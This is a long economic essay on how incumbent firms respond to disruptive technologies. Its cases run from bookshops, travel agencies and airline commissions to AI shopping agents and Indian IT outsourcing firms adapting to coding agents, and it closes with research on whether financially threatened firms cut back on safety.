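We cannot tell from five famous companies how much online selling helps, because writers remember the dramatic failures. Kupfer, Marchand and Hennig-Thurau (2024), in *Explaining physical retail store closures in digital times*, followed 2,548 German clothing and media shops. In November 2015 they asked a representative sample of consumers where they had last bought clothes or media products such as books and DVDs, and had them rate the shop on its prices, service, atmosphere and other qualities. People who had bought online rated the physical shop they would otherwise have used. By early 2020, just before the pandemic, 283 of the shops, or 11 percent, had closed.

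They then estimated how each of 24 characteristics was related to the odds of closing, holding the others constant. Shops whose retailer also sold online had 19 percent lower odds of closing, which would reduce an 11 percent chance of closing to about 9 percent. But the estimate's standard error implies a range from about 41 percent lower odds to 12 percent higher, so the data are consistent with a useful benefit and with none. Belonging to a chain mattered more, with 57 percent lower odds of closing, probably because chains have more money.

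The study measures the survival of shops, not companies. A retailer that succeeds online may close shops on purpose, so selling online could save the company without making its shops safer. No entire chain in the sample closed during the period, so the data include no failure like that of Borders. The study also relied on consumers to report whether a retailer sold online. Some will have been wrong, which Kupfer and colleagues suggest as one reason for the weak result.

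They also found that media shops selling hard-to-find products were more likely to close than those selling bestsellers. Retail advisers often recommend a distinctive selection as protection against online competition, but this result is evidence against that advice, particularly for bookshops. An online shop can stock far more obscure titles than any physical shop can.

In an earlier study of whole industries in the United States, Maris Goldmanis, Ali Hortaçsu, Chad Syverson and Önsel Emre (2010) examined bookshops, travel agencies and car dealers as online shopping spread. They reasoned that the web made it easier for customers to compare sellers, which should move sales from weak sellers to strong ones. All three industries shifted toward larger businesses, as the theory predicted. This fits the German finding about chains. In both countries, a business's existing size and strength seem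 to have protected it better than a website did.

### Travel agencies and the reservation terminal

Travel agents adopted one new technology, the computer reservation terminal, very quickly because it helped them sell tickets. Until the 1970s, an agent usually booked a flight by looking it up in a printed guide and telephoning the airline. In 1976 American Airlines and United Airlines began placing terminals in agencies, each connected directly to the airline's reservation system (Sabre for American, Apollo for United). Agents could now see schedules, fares and empty seats on many airlines and book immediately. By the mid-1980s around nine in ten American agencies had a terminal.

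The airlines often supplied the equipment cheaply because an agency using Sabre tended to book more flights on American, partly because the screen listed American's flights first. Federal regulators banned this preferential listing in 1984. Deregulation in 1978 made fares so complicated that travelers needed help finding a cheap one. The number of agency offices grew from about 15,000 in 1978 to about 34,000 in the mid-1990s, and their share of airline ticket sales rose from less than half to around 80 percent.

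Agents earned a commission of about 10 percent on each ticket, and the terminal let them sell more tickets per hour. It did not replace their existing profits, so the replacement effect did not apply.

Airlines, however, paid agents a commission on every sale, and commissions had become one of their largest costs. The web let them reach travelers without an agent. Delta began the cuts in February 1995 by capping the commission on a domestic ticket, and other large airlines followed within days. Each later cut also started with one airline and spread to the rest. The table shows what an agent earned on two domestic round trips.

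| Date | Commission | On a $400 ticket | On a $1,000 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 1995 | 10% | $40 | $100 |
| February 1995 | 10%, at most $50 | $40 | $50 |
| September 1997 | 8%, at most $50 | $32 | $50 |
| October 1999 | 5%, at most $50 | $20 | $50 |
| August 2001 | 5%, at most $20 | $20 | $20 |
| March 2002 | None | $0 | $0 |

Some airlines kept paying large agencies privately for extra business, but most small agencies lost the income entirely. Travelocity and Expedia opened in 1996. Sabre itself started Travelocity, which showed the public much of what agents saw on their terminals. Five airlines launched a rival, Orbitz, in 2001.

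The United States had about 124,000 travel agents in 2000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and about 74,000 by 2014. The number of agency offices had fallen to about 13,000.

A website could not have solved this for a typical agency. Suppose an agency sold 5,000 tickets a year at $400 each. It would have earned $200,000 in commission in 1994 and nothing in 2002, whether or not it sold them online. Most agencies began to charge customers a fee, but this agency would have needed $40 a ticket to recover its old income, even if it kept every customer. A traveler booking a simple flight had no reason to pay $40 for something that Expedia did for little or nothing.

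Rosenbluth International, a large corporate travel agency in Philadelphia, had long used computers well and invested early in the web, but it did not stay independent. It bought the online business-travel agency Biztravel in 1999, closed it in September 2001 when air travel collapsed after the terrorist attacks, and sold itself to American Express in 2003.

The travel agencies that lasted had customers who still needed them or suppliers who still paid them. Companies paid agencies to enforce travel policies, negotiate fares and rescue stranded employees. Cruise lines kept paying commission, and agents still sell most cruises, because a cruise is expensive and choosing a ship and cabin takes some knowledge. Other agents concentrated on honeymoons, safaris and trips with many stops, and charged for planning them. These agencies generally use the same online tools as everyone else.

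Thomas Cook, the British travel company founded in 1841, is the best-known failure of the period. When it collapsed in September 2019, 21,000 jobs were put at risk and about 150,000 British customers had to be flown home. Slow adoption explains only part of the failure. Thomas Cook was among the first British travel companies to sell holidays online in the 1990s, and in 2017 it arranged for Expedia to supply many of its hotel rooms. But it had also merged with another tour operator, MyTravel, in 2007 and expanded its chain of shops a few years later, just as customers were moving online. Those deals left it with so much debt that, by one widely reported estimate, it had to sell three million holidays a year just to pay the interest.

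Within weeks, Hays Travel, a smaller British agency, bought all 555 of Thomas Cook's British shops. Hays evidently thought that a high-street travel agency could still make money without Thomas Cook's debt. The case resembles that of Toys "R" Us, and it is a reason to be careful with lists of companies that technology supposedly killed.

### How the product is made and how customers buy it

The same travel agencies used both reservation terminals and the web, two computer networks that sold airline tickets. *How Incumbent Firms Respond to Emerging Technologies* (Birkinshaw, 2023) offers an explanation for why the terminals helped them and the web did not. A technology has a *supply-side* effect if it changes how a firm creates its product, and a *demand-side* effect if it changes how customers use or consume it. Terminals changed how agents worked while travelers still walked into the same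 office, whereas the web changed how travelers bought tickets.

Birkinshaw's study followed 58 firms that led six industries in 1990 and traced what they did until 2020. Drug makers (biotechnology), car makers (electric engines) and utilities (renewable energy) faced mainly supply-side effects. Film studios, newspapers and retail banks faced new ways for customers to get their product. A research assistant wrote a case history of each firm, and the research team interviewed twenty executives.

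The supply-side firms moved slowly and ended up in similar positions. Several of the biggest drug companies still got less than 5 percent of their sales from biological drugs in 2005, but by 2020 every company studied got at least 10 percent. AstraZeneca started late but caught up by buying a biotechnology company for $15.6 billion. All the firms in these three industries survived or merged. Demand-side firms acted sooner and changed course more often. Disney lost $800 million on an internet venture it closed in 2001, and did not launch its streaming service until 2019. Some early movers learned something useful, but none gained a significant lasting advantage, and firms that took a little longer suffered no clear penalty.

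This describes the retailers well, although the study did not include any. Borders ran its own site, handed it to Amazon and later took it back, as did Toys "R" Us. Walmart separated its online business, bought it back, and then purchased Jet.com, which it closed in 2020. Birkinshaw's conclusion that early movers gained little also fits the small gaps between the retailers' opening dates. Travel agents adopted terminals uniformly, which fits the supply-side pattern, but faster than that pattern would suggest.

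The size of the threat is a weaker predictor of when firms first use a technology. Terminals posed no threat to travel agents and spread within a decade. The web seriously threatened booksellers and toy shops, and the large chains had websites within three years. Threatened and unthreatened firms therefore look alike in their date of first use.

But all three of Birkinshaw's demand-side cases are about the internet, while all three supply-side cases involve laboratories, factories or power stations, which take decades to change and which governments regulate closely. The firms may have responded differently because websites are cheap and quick to build, rather than because the internet affected the demand side. A supply-side technology that a firm could install in a month would separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

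The distinction is also better at predicting how firms behave than whether they survive. The banks faced as large a demand-side change as the newspapers did, but they prospered. Birkinshaw attributes this to banking licenses, which protected their main business of taking deposits and making loans. Film studios and newspapers still owned films and journalism that people would pay for. Travel agencies and toy shops sold other companies' products, so once customers could get those products another way, they had little left to charge for.

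Walmart also sells other companies' products, and its shops protected it. Those shops are downstream, close to the customer, whereas the useful assets in Birkinshaw's demand-side industries were upstream, in making the product. Whether an incumbent owns something that customers or suppliers still need after the change may be a better predictor of survival. Birkinshaw's distinction helps to judge this, but someone who knew only that the web was a demand-side technology would have expected Walmart and Borders to do about equally well.

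### Agents that shop and book

Amazon is now an incumbent itself. AI agents that shop for customers are a demand-side technology that could replace visits to Amazon's website, as the web once replaced visits to shops. The stakes are large because online sales were about 17 percent of American retail sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026).

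Amazon has adopted the technology and tried to keep other companies' versions out. The consulting firm Kearney credits Amazon's own AI shopping assistant with $12 billion of extra sales in 2025, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). Amazon's public fight with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop, began in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). Amazon won a court order against the agent in March 2026.

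An appeals court threw the order out on August 4. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains the reasoning. Comet runs on the shopper's computer. Its agent takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions about what to click, so Perplexity's machines never connect to Amazon's. The judges concluded that the shopper is using Amazon's site and that the agent is a tool. Amazon therefore could not use computer-crime laws to keep Perplexity out, though it can still set rules in its terms of service. In September the court refused to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

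Meta launched a shopping agent called Muse on September 8, and Amazon blocked it twelve days later. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse, and cited concerns about security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

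Walmart took the opposite course in October, when it introduced a gateway through which approved agents can search its stock and buy (Walmart, *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*, 2026). Each agent gets its own profile in the customer's account, where the customer can see its orders separately. The customer can also require approval for every purchase or set a spending limit. Walmart was already discussing how to advertise to agents in 2025, noting that attractive pictures may influence them less than they influence people (Walmart, 2025).

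Advertising explains the difference between Amazon and Walmart better than security does. Security may well be a real concern for Amazon, but Walmart has the same concern and dealt with it by setting conditions. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expects companies such as Amazon to resist because they make money by showing visitors advertisements and tempting them into extra purchases. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable kettle bypasses the advertisements. Amazon earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, nearly 9 percent of its revenue, while Walmart earned about $4.4 billion, well under 1 percent. The replacement effect applies here too, because a sale through an outside agent costs Amazon income it already has, and costs Walmart much less.

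Other retailers have mostly sided with Walmart. Target lets customers buy through ChatGPT, and Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, welcomed Muse. RetailWire's *Walmart Plans to Overhaul 650 Stores* describes a standard for connecting agents to shops, which Google developed with Walmart, Shopify, Etsy and Target. The standard leaves the retailer in control of the customer relationship. The retailers seem to have learned from Borders, which let Amazon take over that relationship.

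It is too early to tell who chose well, because few people shop this way yet. AI assistants account for less than 1 percent of visits to retailers' websites, according to an analysis by the consulting firm Bain that Wahba cites. In a trial by the payments company Visa, 22 agents each made 15 attempts to buy a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Only 57 percent of the attempts produced a suitable purchase or suggestion. Blocking such agents costs Amazon very little today, but if they improve and shoppers come to rely on them, blocking them will send customers to Walmart.

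Travel companies have split in a similar way. Expedia and Booking.com opened services inside ChatGPT in October 2025, but some travel and booking sites have blocked agents altogether, according to the Ukrainian news report *Walmart впроваджує агентську комерцію, запускаючи власний Agent Gateway* (Сизов, 2026). Agents may threaten online travel agencies more than they threaten retailers, since most of these agencies own no hotels, aircraft or warehouses. A service inside ChatGPT protects their commission only while the booking still passes through them. An agent that can compare hotels and book on each hotel's own website would not need them. A hotel that pays an online agency 15 percent or more of the room price has much the same reason to welcome that agent as Delta had to cut commissions in 1995.

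## Software outsourcing firms and AI agents

Airlines took seven years to cut travel agents' commission from 10 percent to nothing. Clients of software outsourcing firms are now also pressing for lower prices, and it is too early to know how much prices will fall.

The largest software outsourcing firms include four Indian companies, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech, and the American company Cognizant, which has 256,900 of its 351,600 employees in India, according to its annual report to American regulators, *Form 10-K* (2026). They write, test and maintain software for banks, retailers and other large companies. Business Standard's *The great IT reset* (2026) puts the Indian industry at $315 billion in annual revenue and nearly 6 million employees. For decades these firms hired Indian engineers at a fraction of Western wages and charged clients for the engineers'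 time, so revenue rose with headcount. AI agents that write and test code reduce the hours clients need to buy.

### What a saved hour costs the firm

Suppose a job takes 100 hours. The firm charges $30 an hour and pays its engineers $20, so it earns $1,000. It then buys an agent that costs $100 and saves 40 hours of work.

| Contract | Client pays | Firm's costs | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
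| By the hour, before the agent | $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| By the hour, with the agent | $1,800 | $1,300 | $500 |
| Old price, now fixed | $3,000 | $1,300 | $1,700 |
| Fixed price after a 30 percent cut | $2,100 | $1,300 | $800 |
| Client leaves | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the firm bills by the hour, adopting the agent halves its profit. This is a severe case of the replacement effect, because adoption would reduce profit even if the agent were free. If the firm charges a fixed price and keeps it unchanged, adopting the agent raises profit by 70 percent.

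The 30 percent cut leaves the firm worse off than before, but adopting the agent still makes sense. If the firm accepted the cut and kept working in the old way, it would earn only $100, so the agent is worth $700 to it. An hourly firm whose client would otherwise leave also gains by adopting, because it earns $500 instead of nothing. A firm can therefore be right to delay adoption until its clients lose patience, and then to adopt quickly.

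These figures assume that the firm stops paying for the 40 hours it saves. If it keeps paying the engineers while they have no other work, its costs rise by $800 and the hourly job loses $300. If it sells their time to another client at the usual rate, it makes another $400 in profit, and its total profit is $100 less than before. So an outsourcing firm needs to find new work quickly or employ fewer people.

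### What clients are asking for

The most detailed account of the contracts is a Reuters story by Ishwarbharath, Abhirami and Suresh (2026), *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts*. Sandeep Kalra, who runs the mid-sized Indian firm Persistent Systems, told Reuters that clients wanted the same work done faster and for 25 to 30 percent less. In the worked case, the firm could cut its price by 23 percent and still make its old profit of $1,000. A cut of 25 to 30 percent would therefore give clients all of the savings and a little of the firm's existing profit.

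*AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that some clients are asking for lower prices, more work at the same price, or a share of the productivity gains from AI before their contracts expire. These requests are most common in software development, testing and maintenance, and contracts priced by hours or headcount are the most exposed. A firm on a fixed price earns much more if the client secures a price cut later. Suppose the worked job repeats every year for five years. If the client gets the 30 percent cut after two years, the firm earns $5,800 in total, compared with $5,000 had nothing changed. If the client gets it after one year, the firm earns $4,900.

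Gartner, a research firm, told Dhruvaraj that such renegotiations are becoming more common but are not yet widespread. Nomura, a Japanese investment bank, estimates that AI-led price cuts will take 3 to 4 percent off Indian firms' revenue in the year to March 2027, according to Webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). If the cuts are typically 25 to 30 percent, that is consistent with clients having repriced about an eighth of the work, which fits Gartner's description.

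Nomura also thinks the pressure could ease within two or three quarters. Kotak, an Indian broker, expects it to grow as programmers move from AI assistants to agents. Kotak notes that some global banks already report productivity gains of 20 to 40 percent in software development (Webindia123, *Agentic AI adoption by global banks could put further pressure*, 2026). Kotak's reasoning is more convincing because most contracts have yet to be repriced and the tools are still improving.

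Executives told Reuters that they were losing some work entirely as customers used AI to bring it in-house. Cognizant lists its clients' own technology centers among its competitors, but it also sells a service that helps clients set them up. Like Amazon with its shopping assistant, Cognizant is trying to make money from the change that threatens it.

### Fees for results

Outsourcing firms that bill by the hour lose revenue when work takes fewer hours. They can avoid this by charging for results. If a client pays for each invoice processed, for example, the firm keeps what it saves by using fewer people. K. Krithivasan, chief executive of TCS, told Reuters that about 80 percent of the company's contracts for finance, human resources and other business services now depend on results. A person with knowledge of the matter said the share had doubled since late 2023.

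This covers only one part of TCS. *Indian IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals driven by AI* (Malik, 2026) reports that outcome-based contracts are still a small part of revenue across the industry and mostly suit small, short projects. Cognizant signs 45 percent of its contracts for running clients' business processes this way, while Infosys had seen no significant increase. Hourly billing probably survives in software development because agreeing on what a new banking system has achieved is much harder than counting invoices.

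Deal terms vary. Cognizant and the German manufacturer Daimler Truck agreed in February 2026 to split the savings from AI, according to people familiar with the terms. If the firm in the worked example split its $700 saving equally with its client, it would earn $1,350, and both would be better off than before. HCLTech took on more risk in its June 2025 contract to manage cloud systems for E.ON, a German utility. It receives nothing for the first year, and its later payments depend on efficiency gains and other results, according to two people familiar with the agreement.

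Some firms are promising gains they have not yet made. Mohit Joshi, chief executive of the Indian firm Tech Mahindra, told analysts in July 2026 that rivals were assuming productivity gains of 70 to 80 percent over five to seven years and guaranteeing prices on that basis, even though chip costs were rising. If a firm priced the 100-hour job in the worked example at $900, assuming agents would save 70 hours, it would earn $200 per job if it was right and lose $400 per job if agents still saved only 40 hours. Joshi has an interest in calling competitors irrational, but Infosys also told analysts that it had walked away from contracts that no longer made economic sense.

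### Early tools, slower change

Outsourcing firms started using AI early. Cognizant trained more than 330,000 employees in generative AI between July 2023 and the end of 2025. It told shareholders that AI had generated about 20 percent of the code its developers accepted in the last quarter of 2024 (Cognizant 2025). That figure does not measure hours saved, and developers may have spent some of the saved time checking the code.

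Three rivals signed larger deals with Anthropic within about seven months, which resembles the way stockbrokers followed one another online. In November 2025 Cognizant (2025) said it would provide Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to up to 350,000 employees. In February 2026 Infosys agreed to build agents for telecommunications companies and other regulated industries, according to Anthropic (2026). In June, TCS said it would give Claude to 50,000 employees, about 8 percent of its workforce, and set up a business unit to sell services based on the model, according to IANS's *TCS to empower 50,000 associates with Claude AI* (2026). These announcements give the number of licenses but not how much employees use them.

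The firms adopted AI agents while they were still profitable, so they do not fit the pattern of waiting and then rushing very well. Infosys (2026) reported an operating margin of 21.1 percent for April to June 2026 and revenue 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier. The pressure came from clients, some of whom had measured the gains in their own teams before asking suppliers for a share. Investors were also worried, and by late August 2026 the Nifty IT index, which tracks ten Indian technology companies, had fallen by a fifth since the start of the year.

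Infosys' revenue from work outside AI may already be shrinking. At the company's *Investor AI Day 2026* (2026) in February, chief executive Salil Parekh said AI services made up 5.5 percent of revenue in the last quarter of 2025. The share rose to 8.2 percent in April to June 2026. If it was 3 percent in the same quarter of 2025, revenue from everything else must have fallen by about 3 percent over the year, close to Nomura's estimate for the industry. But Infosys decides which projects count as AI. If it has relabeled some older work, its older business has shrunk less than this suggests and its AI business has grown less.

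Changes in hiring are easier to see than changes in how people work. Indian technology firms added 445,000 jobs in the year to March 2022 and 135,000 in the year to March 2026, according to Nasscom, their trade association. They now recruit about 180,000 graduates a year, down from 380,000 at the peak. AI does not explain all of the decline. The 2022 figure comes from a hiring boom after the pandemic, and Nasscom put net hiring at about 60,000 in the year to March 2024, before coding agents were in wide use.

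TCS announced in July 2025 that it would cut 12,261 jobs, about 2 percent of its staff, mostly in middle and senior grades, according to Rediff's *TCS to lay off over 12,000 employees this year* (2025). The company mentioned AI among its reasons for reorganizing, but Krithivasan said at the time that the cause was mismatched skills rather than productivity gains from AI. As of August 2026, no other Indian outsourcing firm had announced mass layoffs.

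V. Balakrishnan, a former finance chief of Infosys, told Reuters that the industry's pyramid, with many junior programmers at the bottom and few managers at the top, is gone. TCS seems to be moving that way. It hired more than 100,000 graduates in the year to March 2022 and had made only about 25,000 offers for the year to March 2027. Infosys is not, at least so far. It hired 20,000 graduates in the year to March 2026 and planned to hire the same number the next year.

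A firm that had reorganized around agents would need fewer people for each job and would charge for something other than their time. By that standard, the large firms have reorganized some of their business-process work, but in software development they have mostly used agents to work faster. Their slowness to reorganize is a milder version of the routine rigidity that Clark Gilbert found at newspapers. They have good reason to go slowly in software, because a firm that bills by the hour loses more revenue by reorganizing fully than by reorganizing halfway.

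Infosys's chairman, Nandan Nilekani, argued to investors that AI is improving faster than companies can put it to use, and that they will pay Infosys to close the gap. Much of this work would involve replacing old systems, since many large companies spend 60 to 80 percent of their technology budgets on maintenance and want to spend only 30 or 40 percent. But outsourcing firms do a lot of that maintenance, so they would earn a one-time fee for replacing a system and lose the yearly income from maintaining it.

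Nilekani compared this gap to Christensen's overshoot. The comparison isn't very reassuring because, as he acknowledged, overshoot lets newcomers in. He also expects AI to make building software so easy that companies will build more and buy less, and he assumes they will hire Infosys to do the building. If it becomes that easy, some of them will build without Infosys.

### Why smaller firms are growing faster

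Mid-sized outsourcing firms have done much better so far than larger ones. In April to June 2026, revenue rose by 16 percent at Persistent and by a third at Coforge, another Indian firm, compared with 1 to 3 percent at TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech. Both smaller firms had grown by at least 10 percent for eight quarters in a row.

Persistent and Coforge are also incumbents, since they sell programmers' time, but they have less of that business to protect. Suppose a mid-sized firm bids $2,100 for the job in the worked example, which a larger rival holds at $3,000. If it wins, it earns $800 in new profit. The larger firm can match the bid and keep $800 of its $1,000 profit, but its other clients may hear about the discount and ask for the same, which could reduce profits across the whole firm. The mid-sized firm has few existing clients who could ask for the same discount.

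The faster growth of smaller firms has other possible explanations. Phil Fersht, who runs the research firm HFS Research, credits smaller firms with sending senior people to clients quickly and pricing flexibly. Large suppliers also used to have an advantage because big projects needed thousands of engineers, but agents have reduced it. Coforge's growth may partly reflect acquisitions, since it agreed in December 2025 to buy Encora, an American software engineering company. Small firms also often grow faster than large ones in ordinary years.

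Large outsourcing firms need not grow slowly. Cognizant (2026) reported that its revenue rose 7.0 percent in 2025 to $21.1 billion. About 2.6 percentage points of that growth came from acquiring Belcan, an engineering company. The remaining growth, about 4.4 percent, was still faster than its Indian rivals have been growing in 2026.

Rohit Tandon, who leads Deloitte's AI practice in the United States, expects newcomers to lead instead, as Arrow and Christensen also predict. In Business Standard's *India's IT giants face identity crisis as AI disrupts traditional biz model* (2026), he points out that OpenAI and Anthropic started the current wave, not Microsoft, Oracle or SAP. Deloitte is hardly neutral, though, since Cognizant lists one of Deloitte's businesses as a direct competitor. So far the clearest winners have been smaller incumbents, not entrants.

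### Who checks the agent's code

Outsourcing firms describe oversight in general terms. Coforge says people remain responsible for system design, exceptions and oversight. Satish H.C., who helps run delivery at Infosys, told investors that people will move from doing the work to overseeing it. Anthropic says its agreement with Cognizant lets clients coordinate multi-step work "with human oversight", and TCS offers clients its "governance, controls and implementation expertise". These are all sales statements, and none specifies the number of reviewers, the share of code that a person reads, or what an agent may do without approval.

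The contracts would be better evidence, but firms rarely publish them. A typical outsourcing contract includes tests that the software must pass before the client accepts it, and a warranty period in which the supplier repairs faults for free. It usually also caps the supplier's liability, often at around a year's fees, and excludes liability for the client's lost profits. Clients can also require a named person to approve any change to a live system, but outsiders cannot tell how many have done so for changes made by agents.

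How a firm is paid affects how much reason it has to review the agent's code. Suppose that review takes 10 of the 60 hours left in the worked job, and that repairing a fault takes 20 hours. A firm paid by the hour earns $100 from the review, so it has no reason to skip it, though the client may object to paying $300 for it. The firm also has little reason to review well, because once the warranty has expired, the client pays $600 for the repair and the firm earns $200 from its own mistake.

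At a fixed price, the firm saves $200 by skipping the review but spends $400 to repair a fault under warranty. Skipping therefore saves money if it raises the chance of a fault by less than 50 percentage points. If the fault appears after the warranty ends, skipping always saves money, unless the client finds out and leaves. Charging for results gives similar incentives, depending on what the contract measures. For example, a fee for each closed support request rewards speed and does not penalize an error that surfaces a year later.

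The client's losses barely affect this calculation. If the fault shuts down a client's online shop for a day and the client loses $50,000 in profit, a firm protected by the usual exclusion loses only $400. Price cuts further reduce the client's protection, because a liability cap set at a year's fees falls by 30 percent when the fees do.

Aarthi Subramanian, chief operating officer of TCS, told Malik that the firm takes responsibility for results even when it bills by the hour. A firm that wants to keep a client may well honor such a promise beyond what the contract requires. But when the losses are large, the two sides tend to argue about what the supplier agreed to do. The American bleach maker Clorox sued Cognizant in July 2025 over a 2023 cyberattack, claiming about $380 million in damages. It alleged that Cognizant's help-desk workers had given a caller passwords without checking the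 caller's identity. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it had performed reasonably, and blamed Clorox's own security.

People, not AI, made the alleged mistakes at Clorox, but Dhruvaraj lists password resets among the tasks that AI agents can now handle with little or no human involvement. An agent might follow the identity check more reliably than a tired worker, but a trick that fooled it once could work on every call until someone noticed. The client and supplier would then have the same argument about who should pay.

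The clearest failure involving AI was reported by Infosys, which told investors that a financial services client had built its own AI platform. The platform generated such poor code that the client's staff were reluctant to use it, and Infosys is now adding its own controls. The client noticed the problem, so review worked in this case. Infosys was selling the fix, and it did not say whether any of the bad code had reached live systems. Outsourcing firms have little reason to publicize their own failures, so the small number of reported cases is weak evidence that their agents are safe.

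Nilekani told the same investors that companies need usage guidelines and "quality gates", checks that code must pass before anyone uses it. He also predicted that within five years outdated AI-built systems would outnumber any other kind, and that someone would have to clean them up. Infosys would presumably want that work, which is another reason for clients not to leave the checking entirely to their suppliers.

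Regulation may give some clients better protection. Diligenta, a TCS business that administers life insurance and pensions for more than 22 million customers in Britain, plans to run parts of its customer service with Claude-based agents. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority supervises Diligenta directly, so it can penalize the company for harming customers, regardless of the company's contracts with insurers. A supplier that maintains a retailer's stock system usually answers only to the retailer.

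## Do threatened firms take less care?

A contract can give an outsourcing firm little reason to check its work even when nothing threatens the firm. A threat might lead it to check even less, or scare it into checking more. The evidence predates AI agents and comes from airlines, factories, garages, newspapers and a house-buying business. Most of it concerns firms that were short of money for any reason, so it applies to a threatened incumbent mainly once the threat has reduced its profits.

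### Owners with little left to lose

A firm close to bankruptcy may take risks that a healthy firm would refuse, because its owners keep any gain while others bear much of the loss. Economists call this *gambling for resurrection*. It depends on limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they put in.

Suppose a software company must repay its lenders 100 next year. If it tests its new product properly, the company will be worth 90. If it rushes the product out untested, it has a one in four chance of being worth 140 and a three in four chance of being worth 40.

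| | Company's value | Lenders get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test first | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Rush, and it works (1 in 4) | 140 | 100 | 40 |
| Rush, and it fails (3 in 4) | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Rush, on average | 65 | 55 | 10 |

Rushing reduces value by 25 on average, but the owners gain 10 because the lenders lose 35. If the company owed only 20, its owners would get 70 by testing and 45 on average by rushing, so they would test. Harm to customers does not affect the indebted company's owners, since a bankrupt company cannot pay for it.

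The argument is sound, but firms often do not behave this way. Managers usually make the decision, and a manager whose next job depends on avoiding a scandal may not want to take a bet that would benefit shareholders. Lenders also expect such bets and set loan conditions to prevent them. Erik Gilje found in 2016 that American oil and gas companies drilled fewer risky exploratory wells as their debt burdens grew, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

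The theory also applies late in an incumbent's decline. A threatened firm may earn good profits for years, and until those profits end, its owners have plenty to lose. Toys "R" Us was deep in debt by 2017, but it had been paying its cash to lenders rather than risking it on online retail.

### Below target and near failure

James March and Zur Shapira argued in 1987 and 1992 that how much risk managers take depends more on what they are paying attention to than on what the owners stand to gain or lose. A manager slightly below a profit target focuses on reaching it, and risky options look attractive because safe ones won't close the gap. A manager whose firm is close to failure focuses on survival and avoids anything that might make the firm fail. This is nearly the reverse of gambling for resurrection, in which the firm closest to failure takes the most risk.

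Henrich Greve tested the idea on American radio stations and Japanese shipbuilders. Radio stations became less likely to make a risky change of format as their audiences rose above their target. With Pino Audia, Greve found in 2006 that small shipbuilders below their profit target became less likely to expand their factories, while large ones below target did not. Small firms are closer to failure after a bad year, so the result fits March and Shapira's argument.

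A firm's target usually follows its own past results. In one common version,

new target = half of last year's target + half of last year's profit

If profit was steady at 100 and then falls by 10 a year, the firm is 10 below its target in the first year, 15 in the second, and never more than 20. If profit instead falls from 100 to 45 in one year, the firm is 55 below. So a firm should take more risk after a sudden loss than after a slow decline of the same size. A newspaper that lost a little classified advertising each year may never have fallen far enough below its target to take big risks.

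These theories are mostly about large bets, such as a new factory. A firm can make a bold bet and still check the details carefully, so we can infer less from these theories about routine care than about strategy.

### Checks that nobody misses at first

A firm may also take less care because care costs money. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on inspections that prevent a 3 percent annual chance of a $50 million accident. The inspections are worth $1.5 million a year, so cutting them is a mistake. But a manager who cuts them has an 86 percent chance of saving $5 million over five years without an accident, whereas cutting the sales force would do visible damage within months.

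Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, explain why safety spending is vulnerable to cuts. The returns come slowly and are hard to measure, companies do not usually track the spending, and much of it pays for time rather than equipment, such as when a factory stops a faulty machine for repair. They cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed it partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

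This can happen without anyone intending harm and in firms that are not near failure, so it should be the most common of the three mechanisms among threatened incumbents. It also has the strongest support in the statistical studies below.

### Profits, debts and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's number of accidents in a given year with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the year before. Using the same year's margin could mislead, because an accident itself reduces profit. The comparison also allowed for the number and length of flights, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and the general improvement in safety over time.

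A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an average airline in the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so the link is unlikely to be explained by some airlines having better managers who were good at both profit and safety.

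The link was strongest at the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest. Reports of *incidents* (hazards that stopped short of an accident) showed the same pattern more sharply from 1981 to 1986. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents. At large airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents, perhaps because richer airlines report more of them. One of Rose's explanations for the difference is that federal inspectors may watch the largest airlines more closely, leaving them less room to cut back on safety.

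A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 complicates this. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent deviation from an airline's profit goal went with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. Madsen, who conducted the study, doubts that managers consciously trade safety for a financial target, but the pattern suggests that airlines close to their target cut whatever costs they can.

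Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found something similar in workplaces. Firms that just met or slightly beat stock analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than firms that beat them comfortably or missed them, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog. If these two studies are right, the danger is greatest when a firm can still meet its targets by taking less care. An incumbent whose profits have begun to slip is often in that position. The studies also give some support to March and Shapira's claim that firms in serious trouble become cautious.

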